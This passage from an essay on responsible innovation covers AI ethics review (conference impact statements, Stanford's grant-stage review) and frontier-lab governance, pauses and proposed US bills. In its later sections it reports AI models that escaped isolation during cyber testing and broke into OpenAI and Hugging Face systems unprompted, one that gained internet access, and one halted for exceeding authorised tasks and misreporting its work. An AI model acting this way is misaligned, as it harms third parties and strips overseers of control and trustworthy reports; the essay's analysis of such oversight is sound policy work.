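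Jessica Hullman describes both rules in an early 2024 blog post, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*. Hullman, who worked on the studies of the 2020 and 2021 statements, thinks it makes little sense to say that consequences are hard to foresee and then expect people with no training in the subject to foresee them. She suggests that authors cite existing research on the harms of similar technology in the related work section, which they already know how to write and often write early.

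A reader replied that authors would then copy the same few citations from one another, whether or not the cited papers were any good. This would probably happen to some extent, but a copied citation can still lead a curious reader to serious research, which ICML's stock passage can't do.

### Too late to change the work

None of these improvements fixes the main weakness of a conference rule, which is that it applies to finished research. By the time a team submits a paper, it has chosen its question, collected its data and trained its model. Suppose the engineers designing sensors for frail people at home first thought about privacy while writing their impact statement. They could add a paragraph about it, but they would have to start again to replace the camera with a pressure mat.

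Nanayakkara and colleagues found signs of this in the 2020 statements, in which authors mostly described the impact of their work in retrospect. This was partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the research was already well advanced. The 2021 organisers put the checklist into the paper template, hoping that authors would see it sooner, but teams generally open the template once they have results to report.

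A question raised late in a project can still change what a team publishes, as when the ethics reviews got data removed. It might also affect what the team works on next. Hecht and colleagues were counting on this, expecting researchers to start choosing projects whose consequences they would be happy to describe. Nanayakkara and colleagues proposed interviewing authors and following their later work to see whether this happens.

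The reader who criticised Hullman's idea also proposed a stricter test, in which NeurIPS would excuse a random half of its papers from the requirement and compare the two halves a year later. Comparing the papers would show little, because the research would already be done. A better test would exempt research groups at random, tell them well in advance, and compare the projects they start afterwards with those of the other groups. NeurIPS has run experiments on its review process before, and in 2021 it had some papers reviewed twice to see how consistent the decisions were.

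### Before the money arrives

A group of Stanford University academics from computer science, philosophy, political science and medicine moved ethics review to the start of a project. American universities already have boards that review research on human subjects, but under federal rules these boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained". Much AI research involves no human subjects in the legal sense, so it never reaches a board.

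The group needed a way to make busy researchers take part. Michael Bernstein, one of its computer scientists, says in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* that "we have one point of leverage", which is when researchers apply for the university's own grants. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which awards such grants, agreed to withhold the money until applicants had completed an Ethics and Society Review.

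*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the review works. Applicants attach a statement of at least a page on their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and say what they will do about them. HAI first picks the proposals it wants to fund on merit. At least two panel members from different fields then read each one, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. Some applicants pass at once, while others have to reply, occasionally more than once, before the panel recommends funding. HAI makes the final decision, as the research councils did with the SPICE stage gate, but it requires the review for every project rather than for a single controversial one.

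Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, much as some NeurIPS authors did. The organisers therefore changed the form so that applicants also had to say how they would reduce the risk and where their research design reflected this.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It required the applicants for all six large projects and ten of the 35 smaller ones to respond to its comments, and it eventually supported every project. For 26 of the smaller projects, panel members raised a risk the applicants had not mentioned. This strongly supports having someone other than the applicants read the statement, and it suggests that many NeurIPS authors, who often worked alone and quickly, missed risks too.

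One of the large projects was to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether software rewarded for keeping students enrolled would focus on those least likely to drop out. In response, the team committed to designing the system for use with a teacher in the room. It also promised to test the system with diverse groups and to work with experts on educational equity throughout.

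The panel got less from a team developing a sensor to detect stress at work, which an employer could use to monitor staff. The researchers explained how they would protect the data, but not what would happen once a company sold the product. They eventually promised to describe the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper they published. The panel accepted this, although such descriptions are unlikely to deter an employer who wants to monitor staff.

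### What the researchers said

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 smaller projects, and 23 projects responded. Of the respondents, 58 per cent said the review had influenced the design of their research, including four of the six (67 per cent) who had been asked to respond to the panel. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, though over a third of those who had passed at once would do so only if required.

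Interviews with 16 researchers suggested a more modest effect. Four could name something concrete they had changed. One of them, who was working on sensors in buildings, said that after the panel's strong reaction "we might flip our whole research approach to being about privacy". Six were at too early a stage to name a change but expected the review to influence them, and five said it had changed nothing. The last researcher said the panel's points might have made a difference, but they concerned data the team had already collected, even though the review took place at the grant stage.

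Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. They did not measure anyone's attitudes beforehand, and some researchers had applied to the programme because it included the review. The answers are also self-reported, and the respondents' colleagues ran the review. All the panel members were Stanford academics, and Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of people from affected communities an obvious limitation.

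The review has since grown. In November 2024 its organisers told the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, that they had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million. In the letter, Stanford HAI (2024) lists bias as the most common risk, arising in 80 per cent of HAI projects, followed by deliberate misuse (61 per cent) and worsening existing inequalities (60 per cent). The letter does not include the number of projects that changed as a result, which would have been more useful to know after five years.

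It does describe one good example. A team wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and while filling in the form, realised that someone could use the same software to design poisons. The panel thought the team's first safeguards were too weak. The researchers consulted federal policy makers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for more help. The panel then developed a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

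The organisers urged the foundation to ask every applicant about potential harms as well as benefits, as Hecht and colleagues had wanted grant reviewers to do. That would extend the Stanford approach to far more researchers, but only to those who need the foundation's money. At NeurIPS in 2020, 39 per cent of papers had at least one author from industry. A company that pays for its own research does not have to satisfy a grant panel, and it can also decide not to submit a paper.

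## Can it steer the companies building the most capable AI?

The companies that build the most capable AI pay for their own research and publish only what they choose, so grant panels and conference organisers have little influence over them. Responsible innovation reached one of these companies through an employee, Miles Brundage. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Arizona State University under David Guston, and Erik Fisher, who developed midstream modulation, was on his supervisory committee. In 2018 Brundage joined OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and was soon helping to decide how it should release a new language model.

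### From a thesis to GPT-2

Brundage (2019), in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged AI governance against Stilgoe and colleagues' four dimensions and found it weak on all of them. Attempts at anticipation were underdeveloped, AI researchers did not reflect enough on their own assumptions, discussions of AI's future involved too narrow a range of people, and the concerns raised had led to very little change.

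In the thesis, Brundage also argued that AI differs from most technologies because it is general-purpose. People can adapt one language model to many uses, including harmful ones its developers never considered. He thought this made it especially important how developers publish their systems and whether they cooperate with each other. Cooperation matters because a company that holds back a dangerous model achieves little if a rival releases a similar one.

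Both problems arose with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The model could continue almost any passage in plausible prose, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. At first the company released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing people found the text, how well software could detect it and whether anyone was misusing it.

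Staged release is a clever response to the control dilemma because a developer that releases a weaker version first can collect some evidence of harm while it can still withhold the stronger ones.

It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, which could mean that the precaution had worked or the original fear was exaggerated, as some AI researchers had complained. Two master's students had already published their own copy of the full model in August, built with about $50,000 worth of computing, so OpenAI's restraint had delayed public access to such a model by about six months. With GPT-3, in 2020, the company kept the model on its own servers and sold access to it. This let OpenAI cut off people who misused the model, and it also suited the business.

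### How far ahead to look

Brundage had been thinking about more distant risks for some time. In 2014 Nick Beckstead, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed him about what responsible innovation could offer people worried about global catastrophes. The notes, published as *A conversation with Miles Brundage* (Beckstead, 2014), describe two groups of researchers who had little to do with each other.

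The Oxford institute often looked 20 or more years ahead and analysed the dangers of particular future technologies. Responsible innovation scholars mostly studied work that was under way in laboratories or soon would be. They thought forecasts had a poor record, so they wanted institutions that could adapt to many possible futures. Technology assessment also tended to focus on moderate outcomes, whereas the Oxford researchers cared most about the worst ones.

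In Brundage's account, the scholars were not very interested in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Social scientists tended to treat apocalyptic visions as something to explain rather than as a risk to prepare for. Brundage thought this might be both because they didn't know the Oxford institute's arguments and because similar fears had a long history of coming to nothing. Many scholars remembered how arguments over Eric Drexler's proposal for molecular machines had drawn attention away from the nanoparticles that companies were actually making.

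One paper Brundage mentioned to Beckstead was the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's 2007 critique of speculative ethics. Nordmann objected to arguments in which a writer supposes that a remarkable technology may one day exist, then describes a consequence that demands attention now, so that the reader stops noticing that the technology is imaginary. He thought that ethical concern was scarce and that such arguments diverted it from real problems to invented ones.

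The obvious reply is that some of the "ifs" have come true because AI has advanced so quickly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced some safeguards to see their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In 2014, this would have sounded like the speculation Nordmann criticised.

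Self-improving AI has also become a practical concern for the people who build it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that AI does not yet improve itself without human help but can already do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days.

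The reply answers Nordmann's complaint about imaginary technology better than his complaint about attention, because a company can write excellent rules for catastrophic risks and give no thought to a care home that replaces its night staff with a chatbot. The scholars' preference for institutions over forecasts has held up fairly well. People didn't need to predict the Hugging Face break-in to see that a company testing hacking tools should have an outsider check its safeguards.

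### The companies' own stage gates

Since 2023, leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that set out which safeguards a model needs, given its abilities, before further training or release. These work much like stage gates. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to reduce the risks sufficiently before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

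This is a more useful form of anticipation than most impact statements, because the company says in advance which findings would change its plans. The approach was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. With the Hugging Face incident also recent, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also began rewriting its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

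Less than a month later, OpenAI launched Astra. Lehane describes two new safeguards for the model. OpenAI monitored everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, and required it to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend, before more staff could use it.

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. That month the company also halted a new model's release over concerns about whether it kept to its authorised tasks and accurately reported what it had done. Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, found it peculiar that anyone debated it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose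 brakes sometimes failed.

In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out new rules for research, use by staff and release to the public. A model now needs a review before it moves from one of these stages to the next. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These changes move some control earlier, as responsible innovation scholars have long recommended. A review before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the models did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them. The company also gave up time that its rivals could use, which is stronger evidence of responsiveness than the PRISMA companies' endorsement of a plan.

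It is weaker evidence of anticipation, since OpenAI introduced much of this after its models had already escaped its controls. The reviews are also only as good as their evidence. OpenAI wants to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Engineers already use them in aviation and nuclear power. In September, however, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

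Reflexivity is harder to judge from outside. Lehane concedes that the leading companies "largely set their own rules" for the gravest risks. Lehane also says that OpenAI reconsidered its position after the recent jump in AI's abilities and now supports some California bills it had not previously endorsed. The company has evidently questioned its views on regulation. But Lehane takes the goal of building more powerful AI for granted, citing new medicines and economic opportunity, and discusses only how to pursue it safely.

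### Asking a thousand people

Companies have also experimented with inclusion. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI system should follow. Participants voted on statements online and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They trained one experimental model on this list and another on principles written by Anthropic. The two lists shared about half their ideas, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories. Anthropic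 later added a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited the exercise for the addition.

OpenAI tried something similar in 2025. It compared the preferences of more than 1,000 people from several countries with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes and rejected others.

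Many public dialogues on science have achieved less than this. The companies had a specific document to revise and staff with the authority to revise it, much like the research council that consulted the public about nanotechnology in 2008. Anthropic could also measure how the public's principles affected a model, which no citizens' jury on GM crops could do.

But the changes were small, and the companies still chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which to use. Anthropic's method also favoured statements that appealed to people with differing views, which excluded the most divisive ones. That makes sense for a product that everyone will share, but it hides the disagreements that van Oudheusden wanted to see.

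The participants also had no say in whether the companies should build more powerful models, or how fast. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a poll in which voters wanted the next US president to back a slowdown. A company could put that question to a representative panel and promise to publish a reply, though it would be asking people whether to limit its own business.

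### Who can say no?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence on a model and its safeguards and advises on whether the model is safe enough to release, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

The SPICE panel was also only advisory, but its members came from outside the project, and the research councils that made the decision had no product to sell. At OpenAI, the people who decide whether a model may pass can also rewrite the criteria, and they run the company that will profit from the model. Like ARIA, OpenAI could publish the advisory group's recommendation with the leaders' reply, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Outsiders could then see how often the leaders overruled the group.

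Some of the rules already come from outside the companies. OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for meeting legal requirements, including those of the EU's AI Act. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public can't tell whether a test is demanding if nobody outside the process is allowed to read it.

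By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on advanced AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic had separately circulated its own draft, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes.

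| Proposal | Who would test the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, whom the companies may pay | Block a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
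| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release and limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities |

The main weakness of Anthropic's draft is the word "imminent". Officials would have to show that a disaster was close when, as Collingridge pointed out, the evidence is thinnest. The draft also covers only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that Anthropic's business interests influenced it. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". A high threshold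 makes it harder for officials to block a useful model for political reasons, but a government could also guard against that by having to publish its reasons and defend them in court, without waiting for danger to be imminent.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure. Under the July version, which its sponsor has since revised, developers would have to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models that only their own staff use. That would matter for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which happened before any release.

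Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its biggest problem is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. By comparison, all of OpenAI's pauses and new reviews in 2026 happened within about three months.

In a joint statement of 16 November, the European Group on Ethics and the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended that lower-risk uses of AI move ahead more quickly, with stronger testing and human oversight for systems that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they also urge Europe to build up its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies that make it. The emphasis on reversibility is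 sensible, because an official who can undo a decision needs less foresight. However, this is only advice, and the most capable models come mainly from companies outside Europe.

The company reviews and the American bills are about whether a model is too dangerous and hardly address its purpose, so a safe model that nobody needed would pass. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing purpose. It would let officials limit the growth of AI's abilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI development. That would be a decision about where the technology is going, but officials could make it without consulting the public first.

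### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

A government that doesn't want to stop AI, or can't, could try to influence which technologies come first. Differential technology development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in the early 2000s, means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues presented it as a principle of responsible innovation. They argued that earlier work had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time, although one technology can reduce the risks of another.

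They describe three kinds of helpful technology. Some make a dangerous technology safer, some defend people against it, and others are less risky replacements for it. Replacements include low-carbon energy and the chemical substitutes that made it much easier for governments to phase out CFCs.

OpenAI applies similar reasoning to cybersecurity. It thinks there is a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems before attackers have equally good tools. It wants governments and companies to give defenders the technology quickly. A public funder can also help, since it does not need every AI company's permission to pay for better defences.

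Defensive and dangerous technologies are often the same. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank or a thief, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests meant to help manage such risks. Safety research has a similar problem, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product, and its revenue may pay for the next, more powerful model.

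Differential technology development also depends heavily on anticipation, since someone has to predict how several technologies will interact. It does not settle who decides which technologies count as protective. A government might regard AI surveillance as protective, while the people under surveillance see it as the danger. The four dimensions would still be useful, especially inclusion, which is easy to neglect when security experts make that decision.

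Companies may also find it more convenient to speed up protection than to slow anything down. When OpenAI published detailed proposals for helping defenders, it promised that concrete proposals on pacing would follow "soon". By December its leaders were calling for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with developers required to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the exact threshold, and how a company would pass it, remained undecided.

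### Can they hold back together?

The companies' best argument is that a careful developer may fall behind. OpenAI says pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement could be hard to reach. This difficulty is consistent with Blok and Lemmens's argument. The companies can also fairly claim that they know their own models best and can change a training run long before Congress could pass a law.

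OpenAI's rules allow for this pressure. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are meaningful, but the company itself would judge whether it had met them.

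Critics think companies should not have so much discretion. Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI in health, told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see", and wanted enforceable rules led by governments. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, saw real momentum for a slowdown but worried that the companies might shape regulation for their own benefit. Anthropic's draft bill shows why someone might worry. Yet Lehane also calls for mandatory national safety rules and argues that independent checks should replace private governance. If OpenAI supports a law that could stop its own products, critics will find it harder to dismiss its pauses as publicity.

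Brundage's thesis helps clarify the disagreement. He asked whether an AI race is more like a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, two situations from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so promises to hold back won't hold without penalties. In a stag hunt, each company prefers to hold back if the others do, and races only because it doesn't trust them to. The companies talk as though they are in a stag hunt. If they are, a reliable way to check on one another might be enough, but if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, only a law or some other penalty will work.

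In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that a standards body could do the checking. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before release. The comparison with brokers is helpful but incomplete, because most American brokerage firms must belong to the authority and a government regulator supervises it.

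Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, warning that neither it nor any other leading AI company was ready for AI with human-level general abilities, and later founded an institute that promotes independent audits. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have since agreed with the White House to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by 31 December 2026. They are also to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by the end of January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies will write the standards themselves, and these are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.
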